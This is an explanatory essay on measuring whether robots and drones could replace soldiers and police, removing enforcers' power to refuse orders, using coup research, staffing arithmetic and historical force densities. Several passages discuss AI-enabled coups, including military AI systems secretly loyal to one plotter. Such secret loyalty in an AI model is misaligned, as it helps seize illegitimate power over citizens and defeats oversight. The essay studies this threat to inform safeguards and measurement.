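# Measuring whether robots and drones could replace soldiers and police

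## Why rulers need people willing to enforce their orders

Every government keeps enforcers, such as soldiers, police officers and guards, whose work is to make others obey. They do this by being present, by making threats and, when that fails, by using force. Over the past decade, drones and ground robots (vehicles or legged machines with nobody aboard, steered by a distant operator or their own software) have begun to do some of this work, a good deal of it in war and rather little in policing. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how societies should control artificial intelligence, have lately asked whether a ruler could one day use such machines to guard buildings, patrol streets, disperse crowds and hold territory without needing many people to agree to it.

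Rulers need enforcers to agree to carry out their orders. Enforcers can instead refuse, stay at home or change sides, which is usually called defection. A machine that only assists enforcers does not remove this choice. For example, a drone can show a police commander where a crowd is heading, but officers must still disperse the crowd, and they may decline. A machine replaces officers when it does the task itself, so the ruler no longer needs their consent.

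### Two limits on a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over their work, describes two ways enforcers restrain a government. First, if a government antagonises its police, intelligence services and army too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, these forces may overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Second, a unit or a single officer may refuse to carry out a particular order.

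An army can bring down a ruler by not defending the regime. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, treats this as a form of disloyalty separate from a coup, and thinks it explains more of why dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to risk itself for the ruler. It has a strong reason to fight only when a radical movement threatens the entire ruling elite. Standing aside is also much easier than a coup, because soldiers don't have to plan anything or seize buildings and can just act slowly.

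Refusal of a single order is harder to define in law and to measure in practice. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion in the United States when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties at home. Soldiers and police in many countries have nevertheless refused to fire on crowds. The possibility of refusal can also restrain a ruler before anyone refuses, since a ruler who expects a regiment to disobey may never send it. A list of recorded refusals therefore understates this limit on rulers, and it would not show if the limit disappeared.

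### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to impose its own wishes on it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) gives the standard statement of this problem. It cites Milan Svolik's figures, according to which coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Rulers have tried keeping the army weak, but a weak army is also of little use against an enemy. They have also tried setting up rival forces beside the army and filling the officer corps from favoured groups, as Saddam Hussein did with Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. Costa Rica has no army.

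McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is less iron than it looks, and their model shows why. A general commands forces of size m, and the ruler keeps defences of size 1. Leaving aside differences in competence, the general's chance of beating an opponent of size x is m / (m + x). Life under the present ruler is worth b to the general, supreme power is worth 1, death or prison is worth 0, and attempting a coup costs c. Whoever ends up in charge still has to face an outside threat of size T. A loyal general can therefore expect b × m/(m + T). A plotter has to win twice, and can expect m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c. Loyalty pays when

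c ≥ m/(m + T) × (m/(m + 1) − b)

If m is 3, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, a small threat (T = 1) makes the right-hand side about 0.34, and the general rebels. A large threat (T = 27) lowers it to 0.045, and the general stays loyal because an enemy would probably soon take the throne from him, so seizing it is not worth the risk of execution. In the model, problems arise when the army knows better than the ruler how serious the threat is, because the ruler may then arm it against a threat that its officers know to be small.

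The symbols b and c describe someone with something to gain and something to lose, and a drone has neither. A ruler whose machines reliably obeyed could make m as large as the budget allowed without buying anybody's loyalty, but would still have to worry about someone else taking control of the machines. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect totalitarian governments to want autonomous weapons partly because such weapons reduce their dependence on soldiers who may one day challenge them. They infer this from incentives and cite no purchase that depended on this motive, though the incentive itself seems hard to deny.

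### Why a few battalions can be enough

Research on coups suggests that a plotter does not need most of the army, so machines could matter before they replaced most of it. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Few officers want to shoot at their colleagues, and fewer still want to be on the losing side, so each tries to guess who will win, and those guesses determine the outcome.

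This explains why coup plotters go for the radio station. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review in Good Authority, points out that a broadcast can persuade the whole officer corps at once that resistance is minor. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to the reviewer in Australian Outlook. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes another version in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotter gathers the senior commanders and announces that all of them have already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent. A tenth of an army can therefore beat the rest, even if most of the rest prefer the old government, as long as they do not know that about each other.

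Capozza's *When Coups Win* also models coups as a coordination problem among elites. About half of all coup attempts succeed, and the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate. In the model, an actor's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre, and having more people adds nothing.

Robot units would not wait to see what other units do before obeying, so a small number of them, visibly obedient and in the right place, could shape what nearby human officers expect others to do. Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power if 10 per cent of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But taking a capital is a different task from running a country afterwards. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was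 dissatisfied with how it governed. Patrolling, running checkpoints and controlling crowds take more units than seizing a ministry, so an assessor who asks whether there are "enough" robots has to specify the task.

### The claim about machines

This idea predates the technology. Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers, and that only robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely", could change this. Roger Berkowitz discussed the passage in relation to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013).

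In 2025 several researchers made the argument in detail. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a head of state or a general could replace soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person, and so stage a coup without any human support. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus more on rulers already in power. They argue that dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon them, and that a totally loyal automated army and police force would end that dependence. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, citizens gradually lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting it, as governments automate security for ordinary reasons such as efficiency and competition with other states. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose governments need little tax from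 their people and tend to listen to them less.

AI companies also make this argument. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wrote in the constitution it published for that model in January 2026 that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed "many hands", and that AI could make those hands unnecessary. The Decoder reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that autonomous weapons leave too few "fingers on the button". In Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026), he contrasts such weapons with soldiers, who can question an unlawful command. Anthropic is an interested party. The Decoder notes its $200 million Pentagon contract and the critics who accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, though none of this affects whether the argument is sound.

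Versions of the argument differ in emphasis but share three premises: rulers need certain physical tasks done, the people who now do them can refuse, and machines will be able to do them and will do them for whoever gives the orders. Few people would dispute the first two. The third combines a claim about capability with a claim about loyalty, and either could be true without the other.

Designers don't have to build robots that are loyal to one person. Forethought's proposals include training military AI to refuse illegal orders, giving different officers command of separate groups of machines, and perhaps banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If such safeguards worked, machines could replace soldiers and still refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors doubt that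 the safeguards would hold under pressure. A head of state often has legal command of the armed forces and can plausibly demand that their equipment obey. It is also difficult to specify which orders a machine should reject in a constitutional crisis, and a war scare would shorten testing.

Robots and drones still need people, including operators and AI developers, who can also refuse. Berkowitz grants that somebody must build, program and maintain a drone, but thinks an electrician can justify that job more easily than a secret policeman can justify an arrest. This seems right about human psychology, but it is a conjecture.

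Forethought stated explicitly in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then, including AI able to control robots that fully replace a soldier. Whether such robots exist, or are close, is an empirical question.

### The case for the machines

Police forces that buy robots and drones generally present them as a way to relieve staff shortages. This is a legitimate reason to buy them. A machine that watches a depot overnight frees a patrol for more useful work, and while officers still make the arrests, the consent argument hardly applies. Armies have a similar problem. Hill and Gerras point to shrinking working-age populations in Russia and China as a reason for both to automate, apart from any fear of mutiny. But assistance can turn into replacement without anyone deciding that it should. If a force leaves vacancies unfilled because machines are covering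 the work, after some years it may no longer have the officers whose refusal to obey would have mattered.

Supporters can also argue that machines would hurt fewer people. A frightened officer may shoot at someone reaching for a telephone. A robot can wait because it has no life to protect, and it doesn't get tired or angry at the end of a double shift. This is a serious argument, but so far it rests on the human weaknesses that machines lack. Establishing it would require injury figures for people and machines doing the same task, and the machine would also have to be able to tell a telephone from a weapon. A machine without fear and anger would also lack the pity and shame that lead people to refuse to fire.

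Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a state with automated security might have less crime and less petty corruption. Enforcers' power to remove a government can also do harm, since soldiers have used it against many elected governments. A democracy whose army could not stage a coup would be safer in that respect, as long as nobody else could use its robots and drones to stage one.

### Indicators, and why to track capability early

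An indicator is something assessors can observe and count in place of something they cannot. They cannot directly observe how far a government depends on the consent of its enforcers, but they can find out how many ground robots a factory delivered last year, how many hours a robot can watch a gate before a person has to retrieve it, or how often it mistakes a walking stick for a rifle in a trial. Any of these can mislead (the delivered robots may be sitting in a warehouse), which is a reason to use several. A leading indicator changes before the capability appears in the field. A score on a laboratory test of robot control might be one.

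Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson on AXRP, suggested two "progress bars" to watch: how much AI helps with political manoeuvring, and how loyal to one person its makers can make it. Physical enforcement needs a third, because a ruler with perfectly loyal robots would still need human police if the robots could not use stairs or tell a person who is surrendering from one who is attacking.

Measurement needs to start before any government turns machines on its population. Forethought argues that safeguards have to be in place by the time the capability exists, and a leader on the way to seizing power may be able to strip many of them away. Use is also a poor signal of capability, because crackdowns are rare and the years between them look the same whether or not machines could have carried one out. Declared purpose doesn't help much either. Forethought recommends judging a factory by what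 it could produce, since a plant for general-purpose robots might convert quickly and discreetly to making military ones. The same reasoning applies to machines that a city bought for inspections.

A rise in the indicator does not show that a government intends harm, since many governments may acquire capable machines and never use them against anyone. The indicator can also fail to rise, even when people expect machines to replace soldiers soon. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years, but armies still recruit people more than half a century later. A count in the early 1970s of the guard posts a machine could hold would have been zero, which would have shown that the forecast was wrong.

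## Deciding what to measure

The claim that "robots can replace police" is too vague to check. Officers do dozens of different things in a week, and a machine may do some of them well, some badly and some not at all. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari argue in *Regulating Police Robots* that it makes little sense to evaluate these machines in the abstract, and instead sort them by function: first response, enforcing the law, use of force, and proactive policing such as patrols. Those categories suit a discussion of regulation but are too broad for measurement, because "enforcing the law" covers both a wheeled camera that reads number plates and a machine that could pull a driver out of a car.

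Ten narrower tasks cover most of what a ruler needs enforcers to do.

| Task | The task is complete when | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Someone learns of an intruder or a crowd in time to act | Hours of coverage per site |
| Patrol | The whole route has had a visit and any trouble has had a response | Rounds per day |
| Guard a gate | Permitted people get in and others do not | Post-hours |
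| Stop and identify | A person who would rather walk on stops, and the name is right | Stops per hour |
| Search | Hidden items come to light on a person, in a car or in a house | Searches per hour |
| Disperse | A crowd leaves and does not form again nearby | Crowd size per event |
| Arrest and restrain | A resisting person is in custody without serious injury | Arrests per shift |
| Transport | The prisoner reaches the destination | Journeys |
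| Detain | Prisoners stay inside, fed and alive | Prisoner-days |
| Hold an area | A district goes on obeying for weeks | Inhabitants and days |

Each definition has to include people who do not cooperate, since they are the reason a ruler employs enforcers. For example, a robot guarding a gate has to stop visitors who try to get past it, because a sign would work about as well on those who are willing to stop.

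For each task, an assessor then needs to know whether a machine can do it, for how many hours and in how many places, and how many willing people it still requires. A machine often does well on one of these measures and poorly on another. In May 2026 the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 wheeled robots on traffic duty. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that they spot riders without helmets, give a polite warning and move their arms in time with the traffic lights. The manufacturer, SUPCON Information, says they are more than 95 per cent accurate and have helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 per cent, but Reuters could not verify these figures. So a machine can probably warn a rider but not stop one, and *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that enforcement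 stays with human officers.

People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reports that when a rider ignores three warnings, the robot's software files a record and sends it to the traffic police. The deputy head of a traffic police squadron told the newspaper that the robots take over routine work and let officers concentrate on accidents and emergencies. The robots are assisting officers here, since a person still has to deal with anyone who refuses to obey.

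Machines can also assist people with some steps of a task and replace them in others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A firm can leave a step to a person, give that person AI help, or automate it as part of an unbroken run of machine steps, called a chain. An arrest also has steps: noticing the suspect, approaching, ordering them to stop, taking hold of them and driving them away. If machines do every step except taking hold of the suspect, an officer can still prevent the arrest by refusing to do that step.

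### Why autonomy is the wrong scale by itself

Discussions of military and police robots tend to rank them by autonomy, meaning how far a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum. At one end, a person drives the robot remotely, perhaps with some help avoiding collisions. Further along, a person chooses the destination and can override the robot on the way. At the far end, the operator gives only a general goal, and some robots already patrol unsupervised. One robot can sit at several points on this spectrum, depending on the task.

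Autonomy is worth recording, but it is a poor guide to whose consent a ruler needs. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, and sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. Operators control bomb-disposal robots largely by hand, but these robots did work that would otherwise have required officers to approach an armed man. An unsupervised patrol robot has far more autonomy, but when it detects an open window or a person in a restricted area, somebody else has to respond.

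A more useful measure is the residual human ratio:

residual human ratio = people needed with machines ÷ people needed without them

Suppose an operation needs 1,000 officers and most of them are reluctant. If remotely driven robots let 50 operators do the same work, the ratio is 0.05. Even if the robots have no autonomy, the ruler can now choose the 50 most loyal people, pay them well and seat them far from the crowd. If only 60 people in the whole force are willing, the operation fails with officers and succeeds with robots. Suppose instead that highly autonomous robots take over the patrolling but call an officer to every alarm, and that answering the alarms takes 400 officers. The ratio is then 0.4, and 60 willing people are far too few.

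The ratio multiplied by the number of people a job used to need gives the number it still needs. In general, a ruler can carry out an order if at least that many people are both willing and able to do the remaining work. Kulveit and colleagues' point about soldiers and police who refuse orders is therefore a reason to count people, because counting robots or grading their independence would not show whether refusals could stop an order.

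The figure of 50 operators is somewhat doubtful, though. Under direct control, one person drives one machine, so each machine would have to do the work of 20 officers. It is easy to imagine a drone doing that while watching a long fence, but very hard to imagine a robot doing it while making arrests. Alternatively, each operator could supervise many robots at once (the number is known as fan-out), which requires autonomy. Autonomy therefore matters as one way to reduce the ratio of operators to officers replaced.

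The numerator and denominator of the ratio should also count staff on the same basis. If the numerator includes mechanics, software staff and the officers who handle what the robots cannot, the denominator should include the clerks, drivers and armourers who support 1,000 officers. It must also be clear whether "50 operators" means 50 people at their screens or 50 on the payroll, because 50 on the payroll can staff only about ten screens around the clock.

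### Posts, hours and the staffing factor

That last figure comes from the staffing factor, the number of people or machines needed to cover one post continuously. A week has 168 hours, so if an officer works about 35 hours a week, one post needs 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 officers.

This is a low estimate. CGL Companies' *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024) measured the factor in Virginia's state prisons. It divided the hours a post must be filled each year by the hours an average employee is available to fill it. A post that never closes must be filled for 8,766 hours a year. An employee is scheduled for 2,087 hours, but the average officer lost 376 of these to leave and 271 to training, and had an hour's break in every 12-hour shift. Across all ranks, the result was 6.30 full-time staff per post, which implies that each employee spent about 27 hours a week on post.

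The department had been planning with a factor of 5.19, so it needed 1,353 more people to fill the same posts. Much of the training burden came from staff turnover. A new recruit took about 840 hours to become available for a post, including some 200 hours waiting for a place at the academy. A force that is losing people therefore needs more people per post, at least for a while, and so, presumably, does a force that is replacing deserters.

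Older British figures give a similar factor. *Police Workforce Comparisons* (2011), by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that 61 per cent of officers and community support officers were in visible roles such as patrolling and answering calls, but that on average only 12 per cent were working in them at any one time. Dividing 61 by 12 gives a factor of about 5. *Valuing the Police* (2010), published under the inspectorate's former name, HMIC, found that 11 per cent of total police strength was visible and available at any one time, with more officers available on a Monday morning than on a Friday night.

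In a city where about a tenth of the police are on the street at any moment, a claim that robots equal "a tenth of its police" could refer to the force's headcount or to the officers on the street. If it refers to headcount, the robots could nearly match the force's entire visible presence when all of them are out at once. If it refers to officers on the street, the robots equal about one per cent of the headcount.

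The same arithmetic works for machines, with charging, repairs and bad weather in place of leave and training. SUPCON told Reuters that the Hangzhou robots operate autonomously from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. That is 77 hours a week, so covering a post around the clock would take 168 ÷ 77 = 2.2 robots. This figure applies only to directing traffic and giving warnings, since no number of these robots would be enough for arrests. It also assumes that the robots can run at different hours. If they stop at 6 p.m. because of darkness, adding more robots won't cover the night.

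Claimed hours can also differ greatly from logged hours. People's Daily Online reported on 26 June that the 15 robots had accumulated 647.7 hours of service since 1 May. If that total ran up to the day of the article, each robot worked a little over five hours a week, and covering one post continuously at that rate would take about 31 robots. By August the company's count of warnings had passed 170,000. At the rate reported in June, one warning every minute and 43 seconds, that count suggests roughly 4,900 hours in all, or about three hours per robot per day. The city may have wanted robots only at rush hour, in which case low use is weak evidence of what they can do. Even so, an assessor should work out the staffing factor from both the manufacturer's figure of 11 hours a day and the logged total of 647.7 hours.

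### What surveys of police time can supply

Knowing how long police spend on each task helps show how much it matters. The best recent source is the *Police Activity Survey (second edition)* from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. For one week in February 2023, operational officers and staff in 35 of the 43 forces in England and Wales recorded what they did on each shift. Their entries covered more than 6.1 million hours. London's Metropolitan Police did not take part.

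Visible patrol took 6.7 per cent of all police time, and paperwork unconnected with any incident took 6.2 per cent. Custody duties took 4.1 per cent. Guarding people in hospital took 0.6 per cent, guarding scenes 0.5, executing warrants 0.4, and stop and search 0.1. Software that eliminated the paperwork would save nearly four times as many hours as machines that did all four of those last tasks. It would hardly reduce anyone's power to refuse orders, and it might put more officers on the street.

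The share of time recorded for each activity depends on which officers complete the survey. In neighbourhood departments, visible patrol took 18.1 per cent of the time. *National Activity Survey of Police Work* (Bennett and Lupton, 1992), an earlier British study, covered more than 1,600 community constables and general duty officers. An assessor comparing such surveys across decades has to match the kinds of officer first.

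No survey of this type was designed to measure coercion. The Home Office list has no entry for arrest. An officer who wrestles a burglar to the ground records time spent on a burglary, probably under "dealing with incident". Protests are one entry among several dozen kinds of public safety incident, which together took 12 per cent of police time. The Home Office also chose February for its survey to avoid the summer and holiday peaks in crime. That makes sense for estimating an average, but a ruler worries about the worst week of the decade, when dispersal and arrest might take up most of police time.

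### Weakest-task and average scores

Averaging the task scores can hide what a machine cannot do. On the British figures, a machine that can do all the patrolling, custody work and guarding could have a high average even if it cannot execute a warrant or stop and search anyone.

| Activity | Share of police time | Can the imaginary machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patrol | 6.7% | Yes |
| Custody duties | 4.1% | Yes |
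| Hospital guard | 0.6% | Yes |
| Scene guarding | 0.5% | Yes |
| Warrant executions | 0.4% | No |
| Stop and search | 0.1% | No |

These activities make up 12.4 per cent of police time, and the machine can do 11.9 of those percentage points, which gives it a time-weighted score of 96 per cent. Yet a government that had only this machine could not enter a suspect's house or search an unwilling person in the street. The score is still high because these tasks take up so little police time.

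*Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of European Commission training slides, gives the general reason, which is that strength in one component of an ordinary average can fully make up for weakness in another. A choice that scores 1 out of 10 for safety and 10 for taste averages 5.5, which beats one that scores 5 on both. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises imbalance and gives the dangerous choice 3.2.

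Even the geometric mean overstates how well machines can enforce rules. Suppose a curfew requires five tasks, and machines score 9 for watching, 8 for patrolling, 6 for identifying people, 7 for transporting them and 1 for arresting them. The ordinary average is 6.2 and the geometric mean is 5.0, but the weakest-task score is 1, which reflects the fact that the machines can hardly arrest anyone.

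Armed forces already apply this rule to their own units. The US Marine Corps' *Commanders Readiness Handbook* (2020) sets a unit's calculated readiness level at the lowest of its levels for personnel, supplies, equipment condition and training. A "No" on a single essential task normally rules out a "Yes" for the whole mission. A commander can ask to report a different level, but needs a general's approval and a written justification. Requiring similar approval and justification seems a good rule for assessors of robots too.

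The economics paper *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the product. For such jobs, indices that average the automation risk of separate tasks overstate how many people machines will displace, because displacement depends on where the bottlenecks are. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, since the tasks left to them become more valuable. If policing works the same way, the officers who still make arrests could demand more from a ruler than before, although the ruler would have fewer officers to satisfy.

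An average is still the right measure for some questions, such as how many hours a purchase would free for a police department. The weakest-task score is meant to show whether a government could manage without consent, and it has two problems. First, it depends on which tasks are on the list. A government willing to shoot people who break a curfew, or to fine them automatically, may not need to arrest them, so the list has to be based on what that government would accept as success. Second, a force that fails at one task can still be useful for others. The Marine Corps handbook allows commanders to send a unit with the lowest combat rating on parts of its mission, and robots that cannot arrest anyone can still seal off a road.

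The larger problem is that a ruler may need only a small part of the force even when machines score zero on one task. Suppose a curfew takes 1,000 officers on the street at once, and machines can do everything except the arrests, which need 80 officers at a time. Leaving operators and mechanics aside, the residual human ratio is 0.08. The ruler needs 80 willing officers for a single night, but 384 to keep the curfew going around the clock for a month, with a staffing factor of 4.8. A ruler with a loyal core of 100 could therefore enforce the curfew for one night but not for a month.

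## How many enforcers rulers have needed, and how many had to obey

The curfew example assumed that the job needed 1,000 officers and that a loyal core of 100 would still obey if the rest refused. Past cases give a rough idea of the real values. Evidence on how many enforcers are needed comes mostly from military studies of occupations and insurgencies. There is much less evidence on the size of the loyal core, and it comes from uprisings in which soldiers and police had to choose whether to obey.

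### How many people past operations used

The usual measure is force density, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, explains that it makes more sense to count inhabitants than guerrillas because most soldiers and police in a stability operation protect and control people where they live, so their number has to grow with the population. Quinlivan collected cases ranging from ordinary policing to long counterinsurgencies, and Goode (2010), in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency*, adds two much larger ones.

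| Place | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, everyday policing | 2.3 (3.1 with civilian staff) | Quinlivan |
| American zone of Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | Quinlivan |
| Cambodia, UN mission | 2.2 | Quinlivan |
| Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | Quinlivan |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | Quinlivan |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | Quinlivan |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | Quinlivan |
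| Algeria, at the French peak | nearly 60 | Goode |
| Chechnya, 2003 | more than 150 | Goode |

The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, mainly because the situations were different. Goode points out that the Germans had lost the war completely and offered almost no resistance. The American constabulary there also had modest aims, such as keeping public order and controlling the black market. In Algeria, the French faced a large armed movement. They won militarily with nearly 60 per 1,000, but then gave up the country.

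Some of the variation also comes from who is counted. The Cambodian figure includes about 20,000 UN troops and police but not the 60,000 Cambodian police they supervised, who would raise the density to nearly 9. Counting all 210,000 members of Malaya's part-time Home Guard would raise its figure from 20 to 58, although many were unarmed or inactive at any given time. An assessor comparing a robot fleet with "the Malayan level" could therefore be off by a factor of three, depending on which count they use.

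These figures also count total personnel, and far fewer people are on duty at once. With a staffing factor of about 5 people per continuously filled post, a density of 20 per 1,000 means that roughly 4 per 1,000 are on duty at any moment. Troops on a campaign probably work longer hours than police at home, so the actual number on duty may have been higher.

Long operations need still more people, because units have to rest and retrain. Quinlivan's figures for this follow a simple rule, where f is the share of the force deployed:

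time until the next deployment = length of tour × (1 − f) ÷ f

A soldier who serves six-month tours has 24 months between them if a fifth of the army is deployed at a time, but only 12 if a third is. Quinlivan calculated that keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 residents in a city of a million people could take up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. A ruler who relies on a few trusted units also has to rotate them, and may be able to fill the capital with troops for a week but not for a year.

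### The rule of 20 per 1,000

The best-known figure is 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents. The US Army and Marine Corps included it in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual as what planners often considered the minimum, but warned that any fixed ratio depends on the situation. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* traces the rule to Quinlivan, who applied it to Iraq in 2003 and arrived at 500,000 foreign troops for 25 million Iraqis. In a more cautious 1995 article, he had sorted operations into bands of one to four, four to ten, and more than ten per 1,000, and called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". A joint manual left out the 20 per 1,000 figure in 2009, and the doctrinal revisions of 2013 and 2014 dropped force density altogether.

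In between, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, tested the rule on 41 counterinsurgencies. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the probability of an outcome changes with some other quantity. They put the probability of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 and at 75 per cent with 40. A standard logistic curve through those two points, with p for the probability of success, is

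ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.046 × density − 0.73

On this curve, a density of 20 gives about 55 per cent and a density of 25 about 60 per cent. Kneece and colleagues read their results as confirming 20 as a minimum, while warning that high confidence might take 40 to 50. That reading seems generous, since the curve has no threshold at 20 or anywhere else, and a planner could as easily call 16 or 30 the minimum.

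They also defined success leniently, counting any campaign that the insurgents did not win militarily, including indecisive wars. A ruler who wants to keep the capital quiet needs a better result than that. Even by this definition, three of the campaigns with more than 50 troops per 1,000 were losses.

Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) used a larger set of 171 campaigns. He found that density did correlate with success when he counted only the inhabitants of the area of fighting. He found no support for a threshold at 20 or any other density.

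The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven such studies, one of them its own. All seven found that larger forces were associated with better outcomes, but they differ on how strong the association is, and three found no statistically meaningful link between troop density and outcome. They also differ on who won. Kneece and colleagues compared 36 conflicts that appeared in five data sets, and all five gave the same result for only 11. The studies are not fully independent, because three of the research groups used data that the same institute had compiled, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency IV* (2016).

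Any single threshold is also hard to trust because governments send more troops where resistance is worse, which can hide how much the extra troops helped. Goode adds that force levels often keep rising after an insurgency is largely beaten, so the peak figure is a poor guide to how many troops were needed. Garrisons can also have purposes other than controlling the population. The German-occupied Channel Islands had about one soldier for every two or three civilians, but the soldiers were there mainly to defend the islands against the British.

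The evidence supports only a range. For a city of three million, everyday policing at the American rate takes about 7,000 officers, while 10 enforcers per 1,000 residents would be 30,000 and 40 per 1,000 would be 120,000. The number needed depends mostly on how many residents resist and whether they are armed. Most of the higher figures come from wars against armed insurgents, so they probably overstate what a government needs against unarmed protesters, at least until the protesters number in the hundreds of thousands.

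### How informers stretch a small force

Forces can be smaller when the population helps them. Goode found that counterinsurgents needed fewer people overall when more of those people were locals. The extreme case is secret police forces, some of which have been tiny.

Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action* (1997) reports from archival records that the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's political police, had one officer for every 25,000 people in Prussia in 1935 and one for about every 10,500 in Saxony a year or two later. These ratios equal about 0.04 and 0.1 officers per 1,000 people. In Cologne, 69 officers covered 750,000 people, or about 0.09 per 1,000, according to *The Gestapo*, the Independent's review of Frank McDonough's history.

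Other published figures are less reliable. New Histories' *Crime & Punishment* (2011) repeats a common estimate of one Gestapo agent per 2,000 Germans. Dividing Germany's population by Mallmann's total of 31,374 for January 1944 gives something close to 2,000, which may be where the estimate came from, but by then the officers were spread across most of occupied Europe. McDonough's maximum is only 16,000, perhaps because the two historians counted different kinds of staff. Przystanek Historia's *Gestapo The Third Reichs political police*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, reports that the force grew from 1,700 to 6,500 between January and March 1937, which looks more like a change in who was counted than a recruiting drive.

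So few officers could not have watched a whole country alone, and Mallmann argues that the public did much of the watching for them. In the regions historians have sampled, private denunciations led to 55 to 80 per cent of charges for offences such as "treachery" (mostly critical remarks) and listening to foreign radio. No law obliged people to report each other, and the Nazis dropped a plan for such a law in 1939. Many denouncers used the police to settle personal scores. Paid informers instead reported from inside groups that were trying to keep the police out.

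The Gestapo also relied on other police. A 1936 law required the criminal and uniformed police to assist it, and Przystanek Historia describes uniformed police making mass arrests and escorting prisoners to concentration camps on its orders. By one estimate, the uniformed police had about 400,000 members in 1944. The Gestapo is therefore not evidence that a few thousand people can run a dictatorship, because most of the enforcers worked outside it.

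East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was far larger relative to its country's population. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts its full-time staff at about 91,000, and the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* counts about 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for every 90 citizens. Staff and informers together made up roughly 16 of every 1,000 people, but only about 5 of those 16 were employees. The informers joined out of conviction, duty, fear, self-importance or hope of advantage, and some young ones wanted recognition.

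Of the ten tasks set out earlier, informers mainly help with watching and identifying. They cannot disperse a crowd or hold a prisoner. If cameras and software did the same work, a secret police force would no longer depend on informers, and the public would lose a real way to withhold its consent. But the force would still need someone to make arrests. The East German government fell in the autumn of 1989 even though the Stasi probably knew more about its opponents than any earlier police force had.

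### Occupied Denmark, where the police stopped helping

Denmark shows how an occupier can need fewer enforcers of its own by relying on local police. After the German invasion of April 1940, Denmark kept control of its government, police, courts and armed forces until August 1943, according to EHRI's *Danish Reports*. *Wie die Made im Speck?*, a study of the police in the port of Esbjerg, treats the police's ability to keep order as the basis of this arrangement. German commanders brought problems to the Danish chief constable, and he dealt with them.

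Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* describes how Danish cooperation with the German occupiers broke down. Strikes spread in August 1943, the Germans demanded curfews and the death penalty for sabotage, and the Danish government refused and stopped functioning. That October, German police tried to round up Denmark's Jews. Danish police generally would not help, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) reports that they refused to let the Germans break into homes or overlooked people they found in hiding. The Germans caught about 500 people, and around 7,000 escaped. A member of the occupiers' own staff, the German naval attaché Georg Duckwitz, also refused to go along and warned Danes before the operation began, according to USHMM.

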